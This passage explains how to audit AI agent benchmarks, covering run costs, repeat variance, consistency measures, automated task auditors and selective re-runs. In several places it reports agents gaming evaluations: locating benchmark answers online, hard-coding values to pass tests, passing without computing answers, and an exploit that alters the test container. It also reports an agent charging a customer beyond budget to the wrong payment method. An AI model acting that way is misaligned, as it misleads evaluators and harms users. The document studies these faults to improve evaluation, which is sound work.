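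Token rate limits have little effect on run time here. OpenAI's o1-preview used 142.5 million tokens for all 75 competitions, which would take 71 minutes at two million tokens a minute. The agent spends most of the day training models and making repeated attempts.

Reducing the time limit, like lowering a step limit, would change the result being checked. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.7% of competitions when given 24 hours and 11.8% when given 100 hours. Ending rollouts early is tempting because a large share of the medals came in the first couple of hours.

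When the time limit is fixed, hardware can also affect the score, because a faster GPU trains more models in a day. When Chan and colleagues tested this, GPT-4o did about equally well with no GPU, one GPU and two. They found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read, so the result may not hold for newer agents that plan around their hardware. *MLEvolve* (2026) and *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), which present newer machine-learning agents, both keep the 24-hour limit. The second paper gives its agent two consumer GPUs instead of MLE-bench's single A10. Because complete runs are expensive, it compares the agent with scores that other teams had already published, so part of any difference could come from the hardware.

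### Longer tasks

Evaluators need longer tasks as agents improve, because agents solve nearly all the short ones. METR tracks this improvement with the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes, doubling about every seven months. In a later note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours.

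METR ran short of long tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that its task set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

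According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent runs for 16 hours. Failed rollouts don't benefit from this speed and can continue until they reach a limit.

Computer-use benchmarks show the same difference between human time and agent work. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. The number of tool calls grew much less, from about 30 a task to 318 with Claude Opus 4.7. If each call took ten seconds, including the model's response, the average rollout would grow from 5 minutes to 53, and running the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* one at a time would take about four days.

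Token use can grow faster than running time, because the scaffold re-sends the history at every step. If a rollout begins with the shop task's starting prompt and adds 1,000 tokens a step, it sends the model about 0.6 million tokens over 30 steps and 52 million over 318 steps. Under a limit of two million tokens a minute, 108 tasks of 318 steps each would take at least 47 hours. That is half the time they take when run one after another, so the limit would allow only about two rollouts at once. Summarising the history would shorten this minimum, as would using a provider that doesn't count cached text towards the limit.

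Some new benchmarks still use short tasks. Those in *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers five operating systems, take people an average of 201 seconds. In its measurements, the number of steps was a poor guide to time. People needed 89 steps on macOS and 46 on Android, yet finished the macOS tasks about 40 seconds sooner. The paper attributes this to differences in how quickly each platform responds and how much checking it requires.

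### Changes during a long audit

The longer a re-run takes, the more likely something is to change before it ends. When DeepSeek released a revised version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving it the same day under the old name. Kapoor and colleagues point out that evaluations before and after the switch aren't comparable. If a switch like this happened halfway through a two-week audit, half the rollouts would come from a different model.

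Other changes at least cause visible errors. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini dropped support for a setting that many scaffolds used, so developers had to rewrite the scaffolds before testing the models. Dong and colleagues note that tasks can also break partway through the audit because websites change their layouts and login credentials expire.

An auditor can freeze the parts that run locally. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a scaffold on OSWorld 2.0, names the dated release it used, along with that release's task files, virtual-machine image and mock websites, so someone repeating the test later can start from the same environment. An auditor can't freeze a model behind a provider's interface unless the provider keeps a fixed version available.

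Finishing quickly reduces the risk that the model or environment changes during the run, but doesn't remove it. By default, the service OpenRouter could send successive requests to providers running the same model at different numerical precision, so the model could vary even within an hour. The order of the rollouts matters when changes happen between days. An auditor who tests one agent in the first week and another in the second can't separate a difference between the agents from a change in the environment. Alternating between the agents exposes both to the same changes, and repeating a few tasks at the beginning and end gives the auditor some chance of noticing a change.

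## How repeats and additional agents multiply the work of an audit

The work of an exhaustive audit multiplies with every added agent and repeat. For *A* agents, *T* tasks and *R* repeats, with an average cost *c* per rollout and a reading time *m* per trajectory:

running cost = *A* × *T* × *R* × *c*

reading time = *A* × *T* × *R* × *m*

An auditor who checks six agents on a 500-task benchmark and runs each task three times produces 9,000 rollouts, or 18 full runs of the benchmark. At $760 per full run, the price of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the 18 runs cost about $13,700. Reading the trajectories at 10 minutes each takes 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person.

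The assumed 10 minutes per trajectory is probably too low. The shop task's final history is 54,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 words, and would take more than two and a half hours to read in full. Even at 10 minutes each, paying a reader $50 an hour would cost $75,000, over five times as much as the rollouts. A model could read trajectories of that length once for about $2,400 at $5 per million tokens, but a person would still have to check its judgements.

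Adding a seventh agent would mean another 1,500 rollouts, $2,280 and 250 hours of reading. A fourth repeat for all six agents would add 3,000 rollouts, $4,560 and 500 hours.

### Why one rollout can't explain a failure

If an agent solves the shop task half the time, a single rollout has a 50% chance of failing even when the task, grader and scaffold all work. If an auditor doubles the time limit and the next rollout succeeds, the extra time may have helped or the agent may have been luckier. The auditor needs several rollouts under each limit to tell which.

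Three failed repeats also can't distinguish a broken task from one that the agent often solves. An agent that solves a task half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. After three failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the agent's true solve rate for that task is still 63%, and after eight failures it is 31%.

Some of this variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that results still varied. They attribute this partly to rounding in the calculations and to the way the software groups requests. In two rollouts of one task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence differently.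 It searched a single file in one rollout and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Two full runs can produce different results on individual tasks even when their scores match. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on parts of user interfaces, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. The score was 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, about 24 in each direction. An auditor who investigated the 132 failures in the first run would have spent time on about 24 tasks that the agent solved in the second.

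### How repeats change the margin of error

An agent's measured solve rate depends on which tasks the benchmark contains and on how each rollout happens to go. Let *B* be the variance between the tasks' true solve rates, and *W* the average variance between repeats of the same task. For a task with solve rate *p*, the variance between repeats is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. If the rollouts are independent, the standard error, a measure of how far the result typically falls from the true value, is

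for these tasks: √(*W* / *TR*)

for similar tasks in general: √(*B* / *T* + *W* / *TR*)

The second formula treats the benchmark as a random sample of some wider kind of work. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured both variances for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran it five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks scored from 0 to 1. *B* was 0.143 and *W* was 0.040, which give these standard errors:

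| Claim | One repeat | Five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on these 87 tasks | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Average score on similar tasks | 4.6 points | 4.2 points |

Spending five times as much halves the error for a claim about these tasks but hardly changes it for the broader claim. Spending the same money on 435 different tasks, run once each, would reduce the error for the broader claim to 2.1 points.

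The share of score variance that comes from repeats differs between benchmarks. On the four scientific tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations explained 46.1% of the variance, and differences between repeats of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%, so a single rollout on these tasks is a poor basis for choosing between agents. These figures cover only genuine attempts. In 42% of configuration-task pairs, the agent finished in some repeats and not in others.

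Small differences between agents are the most expensive to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories by running SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of twelve set-ups. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If *σ* is the standard deviation between full runs, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level requires about

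full runs per agent = 15.7 *σ*² / *d*²

The median *σ* in their data was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a two-point difference takes nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. At $760 a run, the two-point comparison costs $13,680 for two agents, as much as the six-agent audit above. The one-point comparison costs $54,720.

### How consistent agents are

Evaluators use *pass^k* to distinguish agents that succeed reliably on some tasks from agents that succeed occasionally on all of them. It is the chance that *k* rollouts of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. For one task with solve rate *p*, that chance is *p^k*. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 50%, while an agent that solves every task half the time has a pass^5 of about 3%, even though both have a solve rate of 50%. The first agent's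 failures are also much easier to diagnose, because each one recurs.

An auditor estimates pass^k from *R* repeats by calculating the share of possible sets of *k* rollouts in which every rollout succeeds. If four of five rollouts succeed, four of the ten possible sets of three contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the measured success rate of 80% would give 51%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. Counting sets requires at least *k* repeats, so measuring pass^8 directly requires running every task at least eight times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k describes the current agent and doesn't predict what further training could achieve.

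Recent agents vary widely in consistency. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop tasks from OSWorld, *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 on 32 coding scenarios, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 operations research problems. The table compares these results with Sediqin and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Tasks | Repeats | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
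|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 107 | 3 | 14 | 33 | 60 |

GPT-6 Astra's solve rate was 87.2%, and fell only to 84% when a task had to be solved in all five attempts (pass^5). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 27% to 13% when a task had to be solved in all three attempts (pass^3). GLM-5.1's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, although half its scenarios changed outcome between runs.

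GPT-6 Astra's consistency may be partly due to the benchmark, since the model solved nearly every task. Newer models are not consistent on every benchmark. Sediqin and colleagues also examined 180 recorded successes by five agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0. For 68 of these successes, at least one of the five rollouts of the task failed. The 68 include 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 recorded successes.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each repeat but in a different order, so a reader who studies one repeat can't assume that the others went the same way. They used one scaffold per benchmark, and other scaffolds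 might give different results.

Even five repeats can give an unstable estimate of an agent's consistency. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through two sets of five repeats. Results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of the 87 tasks in one set, and on 46% of the 50 of those tasks included in the other. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, which would make it look perfectly reliable on that task.

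### Why one audit can't serve every agent

Auditors can share a list of broken tasks, but what they learn from one agent's trajectories may not apply to another. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three agents each attempted the same expense-claim task three times. Doubao scored 0.10 every time, Qwen scored 0.80 once and 0.10 on another attempt, and Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An auditor who saw only Doubao's results might suspect a broken task, but the higher scores from Qwen and Gemini show that most of it was achievable.

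Agents can also succeed for different reasons. Sediqin and colleagues ran five models in the same scaffold on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and checked whether the agents had really computed their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed that check on 12 of its 18 recorded successes, and Claude Opus 5 on 3 of 20. An audit of Claude Opus 5 alone would have greatly underestimated how often agents passed without computing the answer.

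A faulty grader may go unnoticed until an agent is good enough to trigger the fault. On CORE-Bench, the best agent using the benchmark's own scaffold scored 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, Claude Code, scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after manual grading, according to the home page of Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard.

Differences in tools, step limits and log formats make an audit more work. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues used a model to read the logs and wrote separate instructions for each benchmark. On the web benchmark AssistantBench, the model looked for a closing command specific to the Browser-Use scaffold and treated crashes differently from rollouts that reached a 20-step limit. Auditing an agent with another log format or step limit would require new instructions. A tool failure meant repeating a failed navigation step on AssistantBench but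 any tool error on the programming benchmark SciCode, so the two failure rates aren't comparable.

Earlier evaluations seldom fill the gaps. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of their chosen models run in the same scaffold.

### What HAL had to leave out

The $40,000 spent on HAL paid mostly for single runs. Kapoor and colleagues say that cost prevented repeats and left most of their results without a statistical check. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would raise the total to about $320,000. Price cuts since then would lower that figure, but eight repeats would still cost eight times as much as a single run.

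A single run can't show which tasks an agent solves reliably. Hugging Face cites an early TAU-bench result in which an agent had a solve rate of 60% but a pass^8 (the rate of solving a task in all eight attempts) of only 25%. If the agent had had a 60% chance of solving each task, pass^8 would have been under 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

Kapoor and colleagues left some agents out of HAL. Running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would have cost an estimated $20,000, half the cost of the whole project, so they tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. As a result, a later auditor has no Opus 4.1 trajectories to read for that benchmark.

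They also spent $1,000 on runs with the leaking TAU-bench scaffold before they found the leak, and they couldn't use the results. Eight repeats would have raised the loss to $8,000 without exposing the leak, because every repeat would have included the same leaked tasks. They could have checked for the leak beforehand, without any rollouts, by comparing the scaffold's worked examples with the test tasks.

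The team used a model to help analyze transcripts from 2,184 of its 21,730 rollouts, covering four of the nine benchmarks. The main findings on agents' shortcuts and errors exclude TAU-bench and are based on 1,634 transcripts, or 7.5% of all rollouts. Reading every transcript by hand, at 10 minutes each, would have taken about 3,600 hours. People checked 116 of the transcripts that the model had flagged, which could reveal false alarms but not cases the model had missed.

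In November 2026, Princeton University listed 26,597 rollouts on the leaderboard and said that it had paused adding new models to focus on reliability. The best results on the leaderboard all came from models released in 2025. Rabanser and colleagues, from the same group, have tested newer models, but on two benchmarks instead of nine. Their main analysis ran 191 tasks five times with each of 15 models, for a total of 14,325 rollouts, not counting the extra runs with reworded instructions and deliberate tool faults.

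Faulty tasks add to the work of an audit. TAU-bench's airline section has 50 tasks, but an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of them. Rabanser and colleagues left those 24 out of their main analysis and used the full set only for comparison. Running those 24 tasks five times with each of 15 models would take 1,800 rollouts. An auditor who inspects tasks before repeating them can avoid running the faulty ones repeatedly with every agent.

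### Who can afford an independent check

Hugging Face argues that money now limits academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists before technical ability does. It estimates that one PaperBench run costs $9,500, so running six agents three times each would cost $171,000. If only the companies that build the models can afford reliable measurements, outsiders have to trust those companies' results or settle for weaker checks.

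There is some evidence against this bleak view. Bjarnason and colleagues, a university group, completed 120 full runs of SWE-bench Verified with open-weight models. They hosted two of the three models themselves and did some of the computing on Sweden's national academic system. At $760 a run, the same work would have cost about $91,000. But an auditor can't do this with a model that only its developer can host.

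Prices also fall. On GAIA, with the same scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% for $178, while Claude Opus 4.1, released about a month earlier, scored 68.5% for $562 at its high reasoning setting. Newer benchmarks with longer tasks can cancel out such savings.

Outside funding helps, but it may come from the companies under test. HAL is funded by charitable funders and Princeton, and OpenAI and Google supplied credits for running their models. Nothing suggests that the credits affected the scores, but they could affect which models get tested. An evaluator with free access to two companies' models can repeat runs of those models more cheaply than runs of a competitor's.

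Hugging Face proposes that groups share their full evaluation records, so that others could spend their money on new tests instead of repeating the same runs. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to test the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a score. Every Eval Ever provides a common format for sharing records, with software to convert them from several popular evaluation tools. HAL already publishes its trajectories, encrypted so that web scrapers don't collect the benchmark's contents.

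It is uncertain how much reusing results would save. Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined, but it gives no calculation. Using every run twice would halve the bill, but Hugging Face also reports that running only medium-difficulty tasks saves at least as much.

Shared repeats are especially valuable because they let an auditor check consistency without running anything. Sediqin and colleagues' Terminal-Bench audit used public leaderboard rollouts from five agents on 66 tasks, with five rollouts per agent on each task, or 1,650 in all. In return, they had to accept the scaffolds and settings each team had chosen. If a team shares only one rollout per task, an auditor can still re-grade it and examine how the agent reached its result, but has to pay for new rollouts to find out whether the result repeats.

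## Auditing saved records and re-running only what they leave open

An auditor who has an evaluation's saved records can do much of the audit without running an agent. A model can inspect a task for less than a dollar, and reading a trajectory usually costs less than producing a new one. The auditor then pays for new rollouts only where the records leave a question open.

### From saved files to a confirmed finding

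Suppose six agents all failed the shop task. The auditor first collects the instruction, the container's files, the grading script, the reference solution, and each agent's trajectory and final files.

The next step is to apply a rubric, a written set of rules for what counts as a fault. Wang and colleagues wrote one for Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), their automated auditor. They instruct the auditor to imagine giving the prompt, without the tests, to five competent developers. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task has a fault. A task that is merely hard is not faulty, because the developers would understand what to do and struggle only with the work. A fault is minor if a competent developer could get around it with some effort, for example by reading documentation, and major if no amount of expertise would help.

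In the shop task, the auditor might find that the script accepts totals only in cents, but the instruction doesn't specify a unit. The written finding should cite the relevant lines of the instruction and the script, and a trajectory in which an agent reported the correct totals in dollars. ABA's model must cite a file for every claim, explain how the fault affects the verdict and suggest a repair. It must report no fault if the evidence doesn't support one.

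A person then opens the cited files and looks for an innocent explanation. If a sample file in the container shows totals in cents, the agents may have overlooked it.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, gives a rule that also suits human auditors. If the available evidence can't show whether the agent met a requirement, the grader should mark it as unchecked instead of inventing a test.

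### What HAL found in its own logs

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues searched their agent transcripts with Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. Docent has a language model read each transcript and flag behaviour that matches a rubric. The team first wrote the rubrics as simple questions, such as whether something in the environment had blocked the agent, and refined most of them into full decision trees. GPT-5 then applied the rubrics.

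The table gives the share of failed rollouts with each flag, followed by the share of successful ones.

| Benchmark | Environmental barrier | Broken instruction | Tool failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 56.4% / 2.3% | 67.0% / 44.7% | 32.1% / 24.5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.8% / 28.0% | 10.5% / 0% | 97.7% / 100% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 40.3% / 10.6% | 62.8% / 28.1% | 89.7% / 83.9% |

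An environmental barrier is an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues summarise the first column as showing barriers in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Hugging Face mistakenly repeats the figure as 40% of all runs. The share of all runs must be lower, because barriers were less common in successful runs.

The figure also doesn't mean that barriers caused 40% of the failures, because an agent can get past a missing file and then fail through its own mistake. On AssistantBench, the rubric flags a barrier only when the agent gave no final answer, and a rollout without an answer is very unlikely to succeed. Much of the gap between 56.4% and 2.3% comes from how the rubric defines a barrier. Comparing failures with successes still helps show which flags explain little about why agents fail. For example, nearly every SciCode rollout had a tool failure, including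 all the successful ones.

To find out whether a barrier caused a failure, an auditor would have to restore the agent and its environment to that moment, remove the barrier and continue the rollout. Kapoor and colleagues say this was beyond their budget.

Finding individual cases does not require such an experiment. The team found eight AssistantBench rollouts in which the agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents hard-coded plausible values to pass the tests. In a TAU-bench rollout, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. A grader gives that rollout the same failure mark as one in which the agent declines to act.

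People checked samples of the flags for three rubrics and agreed with 87% of them on AssistantBench, 94% on TAU-bench and 100% on CORE-Bench. They didn't look for behaviour the model had missed, so the true shares could be higher.

### Auditing tasks in 168 benchmarks

ABA inspects tasks on a larger scale. One model downloads a benchmark and lists where each task's files are. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, opens the files and applies the rubric. In static mode it reads only the task, the reference answer and the grading code. In trajectory mode it also reads recorded rollouts and the grader's output.

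Wang and colleagues ran static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them. Another 15.1% had only minor faults. Many of these benchmarks are sets of questions that involve no agent. The rate of major faults was 14.1% for coding benchmarks, 20.6% for those that test agents and tool use, and over 40% for medical and safety benchmarks.

The 25.7% covers only the tasks that were audited, and isn't an estimate for the full benchmarks. To limit the cost, the team usually took 200 tasks from a large benchmark, whether it held 246 tasks or 1.6 million. A few results need checking by hand. For example, ABA reported major faults in 115 of the 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench, which could reflect a fault in the whole benchmark or a single misreading that the model repeated across tasks.

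Reviewers examined 56 of static mode's major findings from 12 widely used benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate applied to all major findings, the share of tasks with a genuine major fault would fall to about 19%, not counting any that ABA missed. Trajectory mode did better on SWE-bench Verified, where reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 major findings.

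To see how much ABA misses, Wang and colleagues compared its trajectory-mode findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed. ABA identified 14 of the 21 faults exactly and three more in part. It missed, for example, a set of leftover installation files that let agents cheat. The maintainers had found some of the 21 faults with the help of model auditors, so the list probably leaves out faults that are hard for models to detect, and ABA's success rate on all faults is likely to be lower than 14 in 21.

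An auditor without trajectories will probably miss more faults. On the benchmarks that ABA audited in both modes, static mode gave a major rating to an average of 53% of the major faults found in trajectory mode, with a range of 29% to 63%. Wang and colleagues take this overlap as support for static mode, but it also means that static mode missed or underrated nearly half of these faults.

Wang and colleagues estimated from 60 audits on six benchmarks that a static audit costs about $0.60 per task on average, from $0.40 for questions about images to $0.80 for desktop tasks. Auditing a 500-task benchmark would cost $200 to $400, compared with $760 for one full run of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified. In trajectory mode, reading a single trajectory as long as the shop task's would add at least $0.27 per task at $5 per million tokens.

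### Two other automated audits

*BenchGuard*, the tool introduced in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, is cheaper because it sends the model all of a task's files in one request instead of letting it explore them. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench with five models cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes. That is $0.29 per task for all five models, about half the average cost of one ABA audit.

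Experts had already revised 17 of those tasks, correcting 24 faults. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the faults exactly, and the five models together identified 20. ABA identified 15 using the same Claude model. On this small set, adding different models helped more than letting one model explore the files.

More models also produce more findings to read. The five models produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, including duplicates. In less than an hour, people sorted through the 272 that matched none of the experts' corrections and identified five groups of probable new faults. One finding the experts had missed was that a reference program discarded two samples that the instruction never mentioned.

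Saved agent work can improve such an audit for little extra money. On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5.4 identified 7 of 12 confirmed faults from the task files alone and 10 when it also saw programs that agents had written. Including the programs added $0.39 to the cost of auditing 102 tasks. BenchGuard had originally found these 12 faults, so these results don't measure how many faults it misses. On BIXBench, adding agent work gave mixed results.

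Buchanan and colleagues designed a third workflow for maintaining Terminal-Bench. One agent gathers the task files, earlier rollouts and public bug reports. A second labels the fault and proposes a repair, and a third challenges the label and runs the reference solution. Human maintainers decide what to change. They repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Some tasks had more than one fault: 16 had instructions that disagreed with their tests, 12 had drifted since release, and 8 had problems with the environment or its limits.

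Detecting drift required execution because the cause is outside the task's files. A script that downloads data looks the same after the data has changed. In one task, a public protein database began returning the letter X for part of a protein, which broke the reference solution. Cheaper models that read the files agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted, with scores of 0.21 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Running the reference solution exposes such a break, but it tests only the packages and websites that this solution uses. An agent might take another valid route that depends on something else.

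The workflow flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that were finally repaired and 15 that were not, for a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. Buchanan and colleagues point out that this isn't an independent test, because the workflow influenced the choice of repairs.

A check on Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from other benchmarks, gives better evidence. People reviewed all 34 tasks in a random sample, including those the workflow had passed. They confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags and found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader that gave inconsistent verdicts. Few evaluations of automated auditors include a review of passed tasks, and without one nobody can tell how many faults remain.

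### What the records cannot settle

Benchmarks differ in how much evidence they save. Zhang and colleagues note that a grader for τ²-bench, a newer version of TAU-bench, can use the messages and the database before and after the rollout, while a grader for Terminal-Bench can use only the final files. An auditor with only the final files can tell that a result is wrong but often not why. Dong and colleagues found that, for agents that work on a screen, auditors miss many wrongly rejected results without the screenshots.

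Finding no fault in a thin record is therefore weak evidence that none exists. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automated auditors could tell failed rollouts from successful ones using finished records. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best auditor scored 0.85 on a set of software repairs but only 0.67 on TAU-bench. According to the paper, a low score alone can't show whether the records or the auditors caused it.

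**Chance.** A single failed rollout can't show whether the agent would fail again, however complete the record is.

A trajectory describes the environment as it was during the rollout, but the auditor may be inspecting files that someone has edited since. If the benchmark's maintainers added the missing unit to the shop task in May, an agent that failed in April was working from the version without it.

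An auditor can remove suspect tasks from a leaderboard without re-running anything. When Wang and colleagues removed the SWE-bench Verified tasks with major faults, the leading agents' scores rose by about five percentage points. When they also removed tasks with minor faults, the scores rose by about 12 points, and some agents moved up or down eight places. But removing tasks that agents usually fail raises scores even if the tasks are sound, so the increase doesn't confirm that the removed tasks were faulty.

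Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks and ran the agents again. The solve rates below are averages across the agents.

| Terminal-Bench task | Fault | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Test rejected extra files that the instruction allowed | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| install-windows-3.11 | Test expected a connection at an unstated location | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| train-fasttext | Grader couldn't load valid models | 5.0% | 3.3% |
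| overfull-hbox | Grader lacked the correct answer and accepted wrong work | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The first two tasks became solvable for many more agents. The last became harder because agents no longer received credit for wrong work. The train-fasttext task may be very hard, or its repair may be incomplete. An auditor would have to read the new trajectories to find out.

### Choosing what to run again

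A selective re-run should start by running the grader on the reference solution, which usually needs no agent. Zhang and colleagues trusted an official grader only if it accepted the reference solution, rejected at least some of the other submissions they tried and, where they tested this, gave the same verdicts three times. For software repairs, the other submissions were an empty patch and the correct patch with one added line removed. For command-line tasks, they included the reference script cut short and a correct result with one damaged file. A person examined any unexpected verdict.

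Such checks can miss deliberate tampering. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any task, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could alter.

The next step is to decide which agents need new rollouts. That depends on the fault:

| Confirmed fault | Agents to run again on the affected tasks |
|---|---|
| Grader too strict or too lenient | None, if the auditor can apply the repaired grader to saved final states |
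| Missing or misleading instruction | All, since each of them read it |
| Drift or a broken environment | Those whose rollouts met the broken part |
| Scaffold or infrastructure fault | Those that used the faulty scaffold or machines |
| Leaked answer | Those that could reach it, with access closed |

If the aim is to rank the agents, all of them should run any task whose instruction or environment has changed, so that they face the same version.

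The auditor should choose which rollouts to re-run by whether a fault could have affected them, not by whether they passed or failed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks that have no faults, and it fails 50 of them. If the auditor re-runs only those 50, about 25 will succeed by chance, and the score will appear to rise from 50% to 75%. The auditor can avoid this bias by also re-running the successful rollouts on the tasks a fault affects.

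Further repeats are useful only where the result is still unclear. One legitimate success is enough to show that a repaired task can be solved. To estimate how often an agent solves it, the auditor should fix the number of repeats in advance, because stopping at the first success would overstate the solve rate.

The savings can be large. Suppose six agents each attempted 500 tasks once, at $1.52 per rollout. A static audit costs $300 and flags 60 tasks, of which a person confirms 44. Saved final states are enough to re-grade 16 of these, and the other 28 need new rollouts from all six agents, which makes 168 rollouts, or $255. If 40 combinations of agent and task are still unclear, five more repeats of each cost $304. At 15 minutes per flagged task and $50 an hour, the person's time costs $750, more than any other item. The total is about $1,610, compared with $4,560 to re-run everything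 once.

The selective re-run skips the 440 unflagged tasks, so any fault the static audit missed stays in the results. A full re-run with the same graders would repeat many of those faults, but it would also produce new trajectories in which an auditor might notice them.

### Adding rollouts where the logs are thin

Sometimes the auditor has many records of an older agent and wants to know how well a new one performs. The old records help only where the two agents do similar things. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to choose a limited number of new rollouts, called probes, to supply the information the old records lack.

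They divide behaviour into combinations of a situation and an action. For each combination, they compare how often the new agent would reach it with how often it appears in the old logs and probes together:

mismatch = sum of (new agent's share)² / (share in the combined data)

The lowest possible value is 1, when the shares are identical. The value becomes very large if the new agent often does something that the data rarely contain.

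Suppose an old agent produced 90 logs of the shop task. In 95% of its steps it worked on the program, and in 5% it queried the sales database directly. The new agent divides its steps equally between the two. With the old logs alone, the mismatch is 0.25/0.95 + 0.25/0.05, or about 5.3. The auditor can afford 10 more rollouts of similar length:

| Ten extra rollouts | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| More from the old agent | 5.3 |
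| From the new agent | 2.9 |
| Probes that only query the database | 2.0 |

The paper's upper bound on the estimate's mean squared error is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of rollouts, so the database probes lower the bound by about 60% compared with collecting more logs from the old agent. Running the new agent is less efficient here because half its steps repeat what the logs already cover.

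In practice, a probe can't jump straight to the situation of interest, so the method considers only behaviour that is possible from the normal starting point. It also has to learn how the environment responds, so it makes estimates from the logs, runs a few probes, updates the estimates and chooses the next probes. To calculate the new agent's performance, it gives more weight to results from situations that the agent reaches often. Weighting can't help if the data contain no examples of something the new agent does.

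Li and colleagues tested the method on a simple grid world, a simulated Moon landing and driving logs from the self-driving company Waymo. The method gave more accurate estimates than using the logs alone or choosing probes in other ways. None of the tests used a language-model agent.

The method would be difficult to apply to an LLM agent. It needs the probability that the new agent takes each action in each situation, and model providers rarely give these probabilities for whole commands. A language model's situation also includes its entire history, which almost never repeats exactly. And because the method treats recorded rewards as correct, it wouldn't reveal a faulty grader. An auditor could still use the basic idea by running the new agent on a few tasks, noting which tools and kinds of task the old logs rarely cover, and using the remaining rollouts to test those.

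### What a shared log must contain

Logs can replace new rollouts only if they contain what the next auditor needs. Hugging Face complains that most evaluations publish a single score, which hides the scaffold, the prompt and the random seed. The audits above suggest a longer list:

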